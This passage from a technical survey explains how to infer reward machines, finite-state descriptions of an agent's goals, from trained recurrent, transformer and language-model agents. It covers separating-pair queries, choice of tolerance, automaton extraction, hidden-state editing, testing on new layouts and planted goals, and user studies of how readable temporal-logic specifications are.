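Shehab and colleagues reduce this work by choosing which pairs to check. Their algorithm starts with all histories up to a modest depth and samples candidate machines that fit them. A random search then looks for pairs of slightly longer histories that end in the same state and that at least one candidate sends to the same node. For each pair, the algorithm counts the candidates that send both histories to the same node and those that send them to different nodes, and takes the smaller count as the pair's quality. With 100 candidates, an even split has a quality of 50, and a split of 95 to 5 has a quality of 5. The algorithm checks the agent's behaviour on the 250 best pairs, adds any that are separating pairs, solves the problem again and goes one step deeper.

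Choosing even splits is less efficient than a binary search. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, every candidate that sent them to the same node is wrong. If it acts the same way, the lemma rules out nothing. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the candidates sends the two histories to different nodes, that each candidate is equally likely to be true, and that different nodes always lead to different actions. The agent then acts differently with probability $p$, and when it does, a fraction $1-p$ of the candidates is ruled out. The expected fraction ruled out is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at an even split, where it is a quarter, compared with half for a binary search.

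| Task | Starting depth | Candidates sampled | Result with chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup and drop-off | 3 | 100 | All 15 trials reached the true solutions by depth 12 |
| Pickup and drop-off | 3 | 50 | Settled on the true solutions by depth 18 |
| Patrol | 6 | 200 | 96.6% of 30 trials reached them by depth 13 |
| Patrol | 6 | 100 | 83.3% of 30 trials reached them by depth 13 |

Randomly chosen pairs did much worse. They produced no useful constraints by depth 20 on the pickup task, and left an average of 378 candidates at depth 13 on the patrol task.

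On the patrol task, the method checked only 250 chosen pairs at each new depth. By depth 13 it had stored about 292,000 separating pairs, nearly all of them from the initial histories, and they took up 0.15 gigabytes. The saving in time was smaller. A complete run took about 3,500 seconds, two thirds of it spent solving the initial problem at depth 6, compared with 7,200 seconds for the exhaustive method at depth 9.

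Unlike the queries of L*, these can be answered by a trained network, because the investigator only has to run it on two histories and compare its next action after each. The experiments used exact action probabilities on a grid of 16 squares, and Shehab and colleagues describe the framework as a foundation, not yet a practical tool. Their algorithm also stops only when a single machine remains, up to renaming. If four nodes were allowed in the stack-and-avoid task, it would never stop early. They suggest testing instead whether the remaining candidates are policy-equivalent.

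### What one environment cannot reveal

Some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data from one environment. The simplest case is a transition that the agent can't trigger. On a recharge map without lava, no history contains red, so any next node for red fits the data. A three-node machine has 27 ways to fill in the red column, or ten under the non-stuttering constraint. The solver picks one arbitrarily and prints it in the same form as the transitions the data support. An investigator should check which transitions the histories use and leave the others blank.

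The payments can also change without any effect on behaviour. Attach any number $\Phi(u)$ to each node, with zero for a node that ends the episode, and replace each payment by

$$\delta_r'(u,\sigma) = \delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u),$$

where $u'$ is the next node. Over the rest of the episode, the discounted additions cancel except for $-\Phi(u)$ at the current node. This amount is the same whatever the agent does, so its preferences between actions stay the same. With $\gamma = 0.9$, setting $\Phi$ to $-1$ for Wet and zero elsewhere turns the recharge machine into this one:

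| Node | no colour | blue | brown | yellow | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Dry, 0 | Wet, −0.9 | Dry, 0 | Over, 1 | Over, 0 |
| Wet | Wet, 0.1 | Wet, 0.1 | Dry, 1 | Over, 1 | Over, 1 |

This machine gives a wet agent a reward of 1 for recharging, and even for stepping into lava. The agent still dries off first. At X, going east is now worth 1 instead of 0, and going west is worth 1.656 instead of 0.656, so the difference between them has not changed. Someone who read the rewards one at a time would conclude that the agent doesn't mind recharging while wet. Topper and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by allowing only a short list of reward values, but they assume that list rather than infer it from the behaviour. When reading a fitted machine, it is safer to compare the total reward of whole routes from the same starting point.

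An event can also matter to the agent's goal without affecting its choices. Suppose the only route to the charger crosses a brown tile, with no water beyond it. A wet agent and a dry agent then have the same best move on every square, because both will be dry by the time they reach the charger. Their action probabilities match, so no separating pair involves water, and the smallest machine leaves out the drying rule. More episodes and longer histories would not change this. The investigator needs a map on which the agent can reach a charger while still wet.

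## Applying the methods to recurrent and transformer agents

In the simulations of Shehab and colleagues, the agent's memory was in a known place, either a reward machine they had written or the program that switched the robot arm's target. A recurrent network must keep track of the task in its hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. A transformer works out its next action from the whole history, or from as much of it as fits in its input.

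Nobody appears to have published a reward machine inferred from a trained recurrent or transformer network, so the procedure described here is a proposal that combines methods tested elsewhere. The closest published work describes trained agents' behaviour but not their goals.

### Automata of what agents do

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) builds automata from recordings of language-model agents that repair software, browse the web and serve customers. The method sorts the agents' steps into types, such as a search or an edit, and the automaton's current node is the type of the latest step. Across twelve datasets, the automata had between 7 and 43 nodes, always one more than the number of step types. Their small size therefore follows from the construction and is not evidence that the agents are simple.

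Such a machine would keep no record of the water once the agent stepped onto a white tile, so it could not represent the drying rule. The recordings do contain longer dependencies. On one set of software-repair traces, predicting the next step from the machine's node gave a loss of 1.07 bits per step, compared with 0.69 for a model that also used a longer stretch of recent steps. These figures do not show whether the extra information concerns the agent's goal or its surroundings.

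Cho and colleagues also built one machine from the traces of four language models on the same customer-service tasks, and it replayed all the traces without error. They conclude that the machine's structure depends more on the harness, the software that supplies the tools and prompts, than on the model. If so, models with different goals could produce the same machine.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the agent's actions and the environment's responses into categories, then learned a Markov chain for each task, which is a machine with a probability on each transition. The learning method merges two nodes only if what follows them looks statistically similar, so a node can record something that happened many steps earlier. One chain had 57 nodes but was learned from 20 runs of at most 20 steps, which gives at most about seven steps per node.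 The probabilities mix the agent's choices with the environment's responses, and the chain contains no rewards.

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) learns formulas instead of automata. In one case study, the formulas distinguish desirable from undesirable strategies produced by reinforcement learning. Someone has to classify the strategies first, so a formula describes that person's classification and may not describe what the agents were pursuing.

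### Querying a frozen network

To infer a goal from a network, an investigator could apply the separating-pair method as follows:

1. Freeze the network's weights, and switch off any random noise that was only for training.
2. Choose a state, such as square X, and produce several histories that end there, overriding the agent's moves where necessary.
3. Run the network through each history and read its action probabilities at the final state.
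4. Count two histories as a separating pair if these probabilities differ by more than a chosen tolerance.
5. Repeat this for other states, give the pairs to the SAT solver, and fit rewards to the machine it returns.

Reading the probabilities directly removes the sampling error that the statistical test in the previous section had to allow for, so one run per history is enough.

The histories in a pair should have the same number of steps. Otherwise the network may act differently only because it is counting steps, which can help it when episodes have a fixed length. The investigator can lengthen the shorter history by adding moves between white tiles.

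Overriding the agent's moves can also produce histories that the network never encountered in training. A network that always avoids a certain corridor has had no training on what to do after walking down it, so its action there may reveal little about its goal. Histories that the network could produce itself are better evidence. On the windy grid, for example, an agent that avoids water still slips into it occasionally, so its training will have included some histories in which it entered water.

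A language-model agent assigns probabilities to pieces of text rather than to a short list of actions, and many different texts can express the same action. The investigator can estimate the probability of each action by sampling several replies and classifying them, but that brings back sampling error.

### Choosing a tolerance

Every observation changes a network's activations slightly, so two histories almost never lead to exactly the same action probabilities. If the investigator required exact equality, nearly every pair of histories would be a separating pair, and the machine would need a node for each history. The solver would soon reach its node limit and report that no machine fits.

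The statistical test does not solve this problem because the differences are real. If the agent's probabilities of going east and going west each differ by one percentage point between two histories, about 205,000 visits after each history would be enough for the test to accept the pair as different.

Suppose that a network gives these probabilities of going east from X (the numbers are illustrative):

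| Labels before the decision | Agent is | Probability of east |
|---|---|---|
| none | dry | 0.981 |
| brown, none | dry | 0.974 |
| blue, none, brown, none | dry | 0.942 |
| blue, none, none, none | wet | 0.058 |
| blue, none | wet | 0.031 |
| brown, blue, none | wet | 0.024 |

The number of nodes needed to keep the separating pairs apart depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Nodes needed |
|---|---|
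| 0 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.96 | 1 |

The answer is two for every tolerance from 0.04 to 0.95. For most of that range, the only possible grouping is wet against dry. A result that holds over such a wide range is good evidence for a *wet* bit. (The complete machine may need more nodes, because its transitions also have to be consistent.)

A network with less clearly separated outputs might give probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 after three different histories. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first and third histories are a separating pair, but the second matches both. The solver can put the second history in either node, so it returns two machines that fit the data equally well.

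An investigator can set the tolerance by measuring how much the probabilities vary between histories they assume are equivalent, such as two equally long routes over white tiles. This works only if the difference between the routes is irrelevant to the goal. Otherwise, the tolerance will hide the goal's dependence on the route.

A small shift in probability can also reflect a real preference. Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds between two actions is $\alpha$ times the difference in their values. With $\alpha = 10$, a change in probability from 0.50 to 0.53 corresponds to a change of 0.012 in that difference, while a change from 0.999 to 0.9999 corresponds to 0.23. A tolerance of 0.05 in probability ignores both. Comparing log-odds would detect the second, but it would also give heavy weight to very rare actions, even though training may barely affect their exact probabilities.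 No single tolerance is clearly right, so the investigator should report the machines found at several.

### What the memory is for

A separating pair shows that the network's action depends on the past, but it doesn't show why. According to Shehab and colleagues, an agent needs memory mainly because it cannot observe its whole environment or because it has to track its progress through a task. A trained network may also depend on the past in ways that serve neither purpose and are just by-products of training.

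According to *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), the standard view is that a recurrent network's hidden state approximates a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possible states of the environment given the observations so far. An investigator should therefore not assume that memory found in a network reflects its goal.

Suppose the tile colours change between episodes, and the network receives only its coordinates and the colour of the tile it is on. After crossing a blue water tile, it turns west at X. It may be following a rule to dry off after touching water. But if water on the path usually meant lava to the east in the training maps, an agent with no such rule would also have a reason to turn west. Or the water tile may have changed the hidden state in a way that happens to favour west but serves no purpose.

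The most direct test is to give the agent the whole map, so that the state is fully visible. If its behaviour at X then stops depending on the blue tile, the agent was using its memory to keep track of the map. However, a frozen network has no input for a map, and a network retrained with one might learn a different goal.

The investigator can instead compare histories that contain the same information about the environment. For example, the agent could step on a particular blue tile and then a particular brown tile before reaching X in one run, and step on them in the reverse order in another. It learns the same facts about the map in both runs, but it is wet at X only if the blue tile came second. If it goes west only when it is wet, knowledge of the map is not a good explanation, unless the network has forgotten the earlier tile. More generally, the investigator can use the simulator to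 calculate the correct belief after each history and compare only histories with equal beliefs.

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using one machine for the rewards and another for the environment's transitions. Having two machines could help an investigator separate an agent's memory of the task from its memory of the environment.

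Leftovers are harder to identify. One test is to train several networks the same way from different random starting weights. Memory that the task requires should appear in most of the successful networks, while an accidental dependence is more likely to vary between them. Another test is to add white tiles between the water and X. The *wet* bit should last until the agent reaches brown, however long that takes, but an accidental effect may fade. Neither test is conclusive, because networks can share an accidental dependence and useful memory can also fade.

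### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

An investigator with access to a network's hidden state can also look for its memory directly. Researchers began doing this in the 1990s with recurrent networks trained to recognise formal languages. They divided the space of hidden states into a grid or clusters and treated each region as a node. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav later used L* with the network as the teacher. This works well for a network that accepts or rejects sequences, because its output is the answer to a membership query.

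Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extended extraction to networks that choose actions. They trained a small additional network to compress the hidden state into a few units, each with a value of −1, 0 or 1, and reconstruct the hidden state from them. Four such units can represent at most $3^4 = 81$ states. They inserted this network into the original one, along with a similar network that compressed the observations, and adjusted the combined network where necessary to match the original action probabilities. They then recorded which compressed state followed which and merged equivalent states.

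In test environments where Koul and colleagues knew the correct machine, the compressed networks performed perfectly in all but one configuration, which reached 98%. A network that played the Atari game Pong perfectly needed only three memory states and ten distinct observations. In some other Atari games, the networks made no meaningful use of memory, while in others they followed a fixed sequence of actions and made no meaningful use of their observations. Histories of different lengths would produce many separating pairs in a network that follows a fixed sequence, although it only tracks how many steps have passed.

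Merging equivalent nodes makes the machine smaller, but Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) point out in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that it can combine nodes with different meanings. They instead start with the unmerged machine and simplify it in ways that preserve the policy's main decision points. The unmerged machine could also be more useful for inferring an agent's goals, because it might have separate nodes for success and failure even if the agent acts the same way after both.

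Every extraction method has to divide the hidden states into groups, and *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) identifies the choice of groups as a central difficulty. This is the tolerance problem again, with distances between hidden states in place of differences in action probabilities. Distance is a less reliable guide to behaviour than action probabilities are, because two hidden states can be far apart and lead to the same actions, or close together but on opposite sides of a boundary between two actions.

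More recent methods use the extracted machine in formal proofs. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent network and then build a finite machine that imitates it, using only the network's inputs and outputs. They can calculate the machine's expected reward exactly, which is generally intractable for the network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) groups hidden states by their geometry, and notes that proofs about the extracted machine apply to the network only under additional conditions. Showing that an extracted machine never recharges while wet therefore does not by itself show that the network never will.

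### Whether networks learn the memory their task requires

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether networks trained on reward learn the memory their task requires. Each task has a hidden automaton that reads one symbol per step. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the symbol is random on the rest. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting node. It observes every symbol but never the node, so it has to work out the node from the history. The symbols determine the node exactly, so this memory is for tracking the task.

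Allchin trained recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, then used a linear probe (a simple classifier) to try to predict the automaton's current node from the networks' activations. Similar networks could output the node when trained directly to do so, which showed that they had enough capacity.

The results depended strongly on whether a symbol can erase the effect of earlier ones. This never happens in a permutation automaton, because no symbol takes two different nodes to the same node. For example, in the machine for "an even number of visits to blue", forgetting a single visit gives the wrong answer from then on. The probe failed on 86 of 103 random permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 other automata, where failure means achieving less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common node.

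The recharge machine belongs to the easier group because the network has to store only whether the latest coloured tile was blue or brown. A network is therefore more likely to contain a *wet* bit than a count of visits to water.

In these experiments, networks that earned high reward usually had the right memory. Of the 106 automata on which the probe failed, the network earned at least 85% of the best achievable reward on only two. The right memory did not guarantee high reward, however. On a task that required the last four symbols to be 1000, the probe could read the node well, but the network earned only 41% of the best achievable.

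A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. Allchin therefore edited the activations to represent a different node and checked whether the preferred action changed accordingly. In seven networks that had received extra training to predict the node, the action changed accordingly in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. In five networks trained on reward alone for a related task, the rate ranged from 4% to 47%, and in two of them the edits worked no better than random ones.

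These experiments also show a limitation of probing. A probe needs labels for the machine's nodes, so it can test a machine that the investigator already has in mind but cannot discover one.

### How transformers track state

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes the positions in its input in parallel, so it cannot simply update a node once for every label in a long history. Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers with few layers can still simulate any finite automaton by using shortcuts. Allchin describes these shortcuts as brittle and notes that they get worse when training gives less information about the intermediate nodes.

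In the recharge task, a transformer could find the most recent blue or brown tile and check its colour. The lookup gives the correct *wet* bit for a history of any length, if the network learns it exactly. Parity can't be computed with a single lookup, because it depends on every visit to blue. When Allchin trained a transformer to report the parity of a sequence, it was 54% accurate, or about chance, on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network remained 100% accurate on sequences four times the training length.

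The length of the histories matters more for a transformer than the theory in the previous section suggests. The proof there shortens long histories by cutting out stretches that make no difference to the machine, but in a transformer each cut changes the position of everything after it, which may change the action the transformer chooses. A machine that predicts the network perfectly on histories of 20 steps could fail on histories of 100.

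A transformer's memory may not consist of separate nodes. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict sequences generated by processes with hidden states. They found that a linear map could recover the correct belief about the hidden state from the network's activations. These beliefs can take many values, so any division into a few nodes would be partly arbitrary. They are also beliefs about the source of the data, so finding the same kind of pattern in an agent would be evidence that it tracks its environment, not that it has a goal.

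Also in 2024, Vafa and colleagues used the idea behind the Myhill-Nerode theorem to test whether a generative model has a consistent picture of the world. They checked whether the model treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same state, and whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. A transformer trained on taxi routes in New York nearly always proposed legal turns, but its implied map of the city was inconsistent. An investigator can use both checks. Separating pairs show where the machine must distinguish two histories, but the investigator should also confirm that histories sent to the same node lead to the same actions.

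Allchin also ran a preliminary test on Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On tasks that required counting, the probe achieved 0.48 to 0.62 of the possible improvement with 8 steps, but only 0.13 to 0.25 with 24. Useful memory can therefore fade, so fading alone doesn't identify a leftover. These are small models from 2024, and Allchin didn't let them write out their reasoning. An agent that can write "I am wet" in its notes doesn't need to reconstruct that fact from the whole history at each step, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

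### Why an automaton of the policy is not a goal

A network outputs an action after every history, so a version of L* that records actions can learn a machine for the network's policy. Koul and colleagues extract the same kind of machine. Learning the network's goal with L* would require membership queries that the network cannot answer.

A policy machine for the recharge agent lists an action for each of the 128 combinations of square and *wet* bit. If someone moves the charger, the listed actions still lead to its old position. A reward machine contains no routes, so an investigator can use it to calculate where an agent with that goal should go on the new map. If the network goes to the charger's new position, the reward machine has predicted something the policy machine could not. If the network goes to the old position, the policy machine was the better description.

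Adding rewards to a policy machine doesn't by itself turn it into a goal. Suppose that the machine gives action $a$ the probability $\pi(a \mid s,u)$ in state $s$ and node $u$. Under the model with an entropy bonus from the previous section, set the reward for that action to

$$r(s,u,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s,u).$$

If the value of every later state is zero, the value of the current state is

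$$V(s,u) = \lambda \ln \sum_a e^{r(s,u,a)/\lambda} = \lambda \ln \sum_a \pi(a \mid s,u) = 0.$$

The assumption is therefore consistent, and the optimal policy for this reward is $\pi$. Such a reward exists for any policy that gives every action some probability, including one that acts at random or repeats useless behaviour, so the existence of a reward machine that fits the network proves nothing.

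The result becomes informative when a much smaller set of rewards also fits. In the simple form, the three-node recharge machine has only 15 reward values, which together with the known dynamics must account for up to 768 action probabilities. Most policies would not fit so few rewards. If a network's policy does, the investigator has found a regularity in its behaviour that the list of actions did not show.

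### Whether to expect a compact goal

A compact goal is most plausible when a network has learned to act well on many different maps. A network that stored a fixed route for each map would need more memory as the number of maps grew, and it would fail on a new one. A rule such as "dry off before recharging" stays the same on every map. Koul and colleagues' three-state machine for Pong shows that a network with a large continuous memory can behave as if it had a very small one.

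Many practical tasks may also need only simple memory. Allchin derived automata from seven real process logs, including records of procurement, loan applications and traffic fines. None of the automata was a permutation automaton, and trained agents could learn all seven. However, the automata only approximated the original workflows, and seven examples are too few to show how common such tasks are.

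There are also good reasons to doubt that a given network has a compact goal. If it always trained on the same map, memorising a route earns it as much reward as learning a general rule. The Atari networks that ignored their memory or their observations still performed well, so good performance does not require the structure an investigator might expect. If a network relies on shortcuts that produce the right behaviour only up to a certain sequence length, no small machine describes it at every length.

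The goal of a language-model agent also depends on its instructions. The same network may book a flight in one episode and repair a program in the next, so a reward machine inferred from one prompt describes the network together with that prompt. A goal that belonged to the network alone would persist across prompts, and an investigator could look for one by giving the agent the same choice under many different instructions.

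On this evidence, an investigator should test whether an agent has a compact goal rather than assume it does. The case for a compact goal is reasonable for a small recurrent agent that trained on varied maps and only needs to remember which of a few events happened last. The case is much weaker for a transformer that trained on short episodes, or for an agent whose task requires exact counting.

### The problem of scale

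In principle, every recurrent network on a real computer is a finite automaton. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) notes that a network with $B$ bits of internal state has at most $2^B$ states. If each of the 128 hidden units in Allchin's networks takes 32 bits, $B$ is 4,096 and the limit is about $10^{1233}$ states. The existence of this automaton does not guarantee that anyone could find or read it. With that many states, the formula for the necessary length of the histories would give a bound of no practical use.

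Even with a small machine, the number of possible histories is a serious obstacle, as it was on the grid of 16 squares. Cho and colleagues studied software-repair agents with 24 types of step, which allow about $6 \times 10^{13}$ sequences of ten steps, and real runs can last for hundreds of steps. Choosing informative pairs reduces the number of queries, but someone still has to run the remaining ones. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) points out that an agent working in live software cannot be queried thousands of times, so its method learns from two to ten recorded runs instead.

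With language-model agents, the current state is also hard to hold fixed. In a software task, the state includes the contents of every file, and two routes rarely leave all of them identical, whereas two routes on the grid can end on the same square. The investigator could restore a saved copy of the files and give the agent two different records of how they were produced. Each record would have to be consistent with the files, or the agent might respond to the inconsistency.

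An easier experiment would test whether an agent's memory of one event affects one decision. For example, an agent may have instructions to get approval before it publishes a change. The investigator can give it the same files with two histories of equal length, one in which a reviewer approved the change and one in which the reviewer commented on something else, and compare how often it publishes. This would not recover the agent's whole reward machine, but if the difference is large, it needs only a few dozen samples for each history.

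## Testing an inferred goal

A reward machine that fits every recorded action can still describe the wrong goal, because the search selected it for that fit. An investigator can check for this in five ways, each of which can catch errors that the others miss.

### Predicting choices the search did not use

The simplest check is to hold out some of the agent's choices from the search and see how well the inferred machine predicts them. Its score means little without simpler models to compare it with. One is a table of habits, which lists how often the agent took each action on each square. Another is a memoryless reward that depends only on the square. A third is a finite-state controller of the kind that Hudák and colleagues extract from recurrent networks. It has memory but outputs actions instead of rewards.

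If the investigator holds out steps at random, most of them will repeat a choice that is still in the record, and the table of habits will predict them as well as any goal could. Holding out every choice made on certain squares is a better test. The table has no entries for those squares, so it can only give each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. A reward machine that has only memorised the record gains nothing over the table, but one that gives 0.9 to the agent's actual move gains $\ln(0.9/0.25) \approx 1.28$ nats per choice, or about 26 nats over 20 choices.

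A missing rule may barely change the average accuracy over all the held-out choices. Suppose the drying rule matters for only 10 of 1,000 choices, and the agent follows its goal 98% of the time. The true machine then predicts about 98% of the choices correctly, and a machine without the rule predicts about 97%. The investigator should therefore score those 10 choices separately. A missing rule may not change the reward that a new agent earns at all, which is what Topper and colleagues measured.

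### Changing the layout

Testing a goal's predictions on one map does not show whether the goal will work on another. In the lava example from the first section, the reward that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues inferred worked on the original map with a discount factor of 0.69, but led the agent into the lava after they removed a charging tile.

For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 10 for recharging, which ends the episode, and a reward of −2 for each step on lava.

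| Route | Value with discount 0.69 | Value with discount 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| First charger, 4 moves, no lava | 3.29 | 8.57 |
| Second charger, 5 moves, lava on the third | 1.31 | 6.34 |
| Second charger, 9 moves, no lava | 0.51 | 6.63 |

While the first charger is there, the best route is safe under both discount factors, so the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal a problem. Without that charger, the agent crosses the lava if the discount factor is 0.69 and goes round it if the discount factor is 0.95. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can avoid the lava with a different discount factor, but whoever chooses it would already have to know the right behaviour.

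The formula "never red" rejects the lava route whatever the discount factor, but it doesn't prevent every failure of this kind. If the only route to the remaining charger crosses lava, every possible trace fails the specification, so the agent has no reason to stay out of the lava. On a windy map with a step limit, an agent that maximises its chance of success may also walk close to the lava to arrive in time.

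A formula also depends on its labels. If the lava on the new map is orange and the labelling function counts only red tiles as lava, the formula accepts a route through it. A trained network may also use different labels from the formula. It might avoid certain coordinates, or dark tiles, which happened to coincide with red in the recordings. The investigator can separate these explanations by changing the lava's position and colour one at a time.

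New layouts can also distinguish a goal from a rule of thumb such as "if wet, go to the nearest brown tile". Suppose the path to the nearest brown tile runs directly above eight squares of lava, and the wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32 at each move. The agent has a 22% chance of falling in. A safe path to another brown tile adds two moves to the whole trip, which reduces the discounted reward by 19% with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent pursuing the goal should take the longer path. If the lava covers only four squares, the risk is 12%, and it should take the shorter one. An agent following the rule of thumb would take the shorter path in both layouts.

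A network may also fail on a new map because it can't find its way around. To check for this, the investigator can start the agent dry on the same map. If it still can't reach the charger, its failure to dry off when wet is weak evidence about its goal.

### Histories on which the candidates disagree

Several candidates may pass both checks if the agent's choices so far don't distinguish them. The investigator then needs histories after which the candidates predict different actions. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) automates a similar search for formulas. Its algorithm keeps every formula up to a given size that fits the labelled traces. It compares its current choice with a rival, finds a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks a teacher for the correct label. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two.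 If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the algorithm discards the rival without asking the teacher.

In tests with 36 target formulas and a simulated teacher, the algorithm identified every target when it compared all the rival formulas. There were up to 5.1 million candidates, but after ten initial traces the algorithm needed an average of only 6.2 further queries when any trace was allowed, and 2.5 when traces had to be feasible in a given environment. The second average is probably lower partly because formulas that agree on every feasible trace count as equivalent in that environment. The guarantee holds only if the true formula is among the candidates.

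A trained network cannot label a trace, so an investigator would have to compare predicted actions instead. Roy and Huang's results on hints may be useful for language-model agents, which can describe their own goals but may do so incorrectly. When their algorithm used hints only to decide which rivals to compare first, even wrong hints never prevented it from finding the target. An investigator could use an agent's description of its goal in the same way.

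Suppose that the investigator finds 20 choices for which machine A gives one action a probability of 0.9 and machine B gives it 0.1. The agent takes A's preferred action 17 times. Each match favours A by a factor of 9 and each miss favours B by the same factor, so the difference in log-likelihood is

$$(17 - 3)\ln 9 \approx 30.8 \text{ nats,}$$

or about $2 \times 10^{13}$ to 1 in favour of A.

This shows that A fits the choices much better than B, but not that A is right. A third model that gives each action a probability of 0.5 fits only 5.2 nats worse than A, a likelihood ratio of about 175 to 1. If A had matched 12 of the 20 choices, it would still have fit 8.8 nats better than B, but 5.8 nats worse than the third model. The investigator should therefore check whether A's number of matches is plausible for a machine that is right 90% of the time. Such a machine gets 17 or fewer matches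 in about 32% of 20-choice tests, but 12 or fewer in only about 0.04%.

Suppose five of the 20 histories were much longer than the rest. All three misses would fall among those five by chance less than 1% of the time, so this pattern would suggest that the network forgets, or that it uses something A leaves out. The calculation also assumes 20 independent choices, so repeated runs of a deterministic network on one history count only once.

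### Overwriting the memory

An inferred machine can predict a network's choices even if the network arrives at them in another way. To test whether a *wet* bit controls the behaviour, the investigator can change the part of the network's hidden state that seems to encode the bit, then let the network run and see what it does next.

An investigator can find that part by recording pairs of runs that end at X and differ only in whether the agent is wet. The investigator then adds the average difference between the wet and dry hidden states to the hidden state of a dry agent. If the machine is right, the agent should turn west, visit the brown tile, return and recharge, and the edit should have no further effect. On a map with the brown tile to the north, the same edit should send the agent north. If it still goes west, the edit has probably changed a stored action rather than a record of being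 wet.

Replacing the entire hidden state would prove very little. A recurrent network's next action depends only on its hidden state and current input, so a dry agent given a wet agent's entire hidden state must act like the wet agent. *ALER* (2026) proves that wet and dry agents' hidden states must differ if the agents always choose correctly, but the proof does not locate the difference or show that it is simple enough to edit.

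Reading the memory is easier than showing that the network uses it. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), a linear classifier recovered the automaton's node from a predictor network's hidden state with about 99.6% accuracy on two tasks for a four-legged robot and 94% on a gridworld task that requires unlimited counting. The hidden state clearly contained this information, but the experiment did not change it to test whether the network used it. In Allchin's editing experiments from the previous section, some edits to networks trained on reward alone worked no better than random edits.

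Random edits of the same size are therefore an essential control. The investigator should also try the *wet* edit in places where wet and dry agents act the same way, such as the corridor far from the charger. If the edit changes the agent's action there too, it is probably disrupting the network in general. A failed edit is less informative, because the network may store the same fact in several places. A transformer can also attend to the blue tile again after the edit and recover the original information.

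Even a successful edit is evidence only about the memory. A policy machine with a *wet* bit would produce the same result on a familiar map, so the investigator still needs new layouts to test the rewards.

### Planting a known goal

The other checks test one inferred goal. To find out how reliable the inference method is, an investigator can train many agents on known reward machines, run the method on each agent without revealing its machine, and count how often the method finds the right one. Any machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one should count as right.

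Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Allchin trained agents on known automata but did not try to infer the automata from the agents' behaviour. Shehab and colleagues (2025) inferred known machines from behaviour, and Shehab and colleagues (2026) did so without labels, but their gridworld experiments used exact optimal policies, so those agents could not have learned the wrong goal.

A trained network can learn a different goal from the one it was trained on. If an agent trained on the drying rule learned the fixed sequence "brown, then yellow" instead, a method that reported the fixed sequence would be correct, but scoring it against the drying rule would count this as an error. The investigator can reduce this problem by first testing the method on networks trained to imitate the optimal policy for a known reward machine on many maps, after checking that they also imitate it on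 the test maps. If the method works on these networks but often fails on networks trained from reward, the second group may have learned different goals.

The test should also include networks with no planted goal, such as ones with random weights or ones trained to repeat fixed routes. Suppose the method reports the drying rule for 90% of networks that have it and 10% of those that don't. A positive report is then right 90% of the time if half of all networks have the rule, but only 50% of the time if one in ten does.

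Small tests leave considerable uncertainty about a method's success rate. A method with a true success rate of 86% would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on all 20 planted goals. The planted goals should also resemble the suspected one, because success on a task where every episode uses the memory is weak evidence that the method can find a rule the agent rarely needs.

### Whether people can read the result

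The investigator also has to understand the inferred goal. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues claim that the rules for combining specifications are typically easy to interpret, and other researchers make a similar claim for temporal logic as a whole. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed their specifications were interpretable, but none had tested this on anyone except their own authors.

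Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The test used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical conditions and time limits to the operators in the first section. Each participant saw 30 specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

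On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have been right about 50% of the time. Participants tended to give that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Translating the formulas into English or showing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

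The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols. The past-time formula for the recharge task has 17, so it would have been among the shortest, although it has no numbers or time limits.

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to each judge ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only read the specifications. Two others also drew example paths, and one of these received feedback on whether the paths satisfied the specification. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The three groups' scores of 62%, 66% and 67% did not differ significantly, although drawing the paths roughly doubled the time people took.

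The examples may even have misled some participants. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They had apparently found a few ways for the robot to win and concluded that it always would. One participant looked for flaws in a better way, by imagining that the robot was trying to lose.

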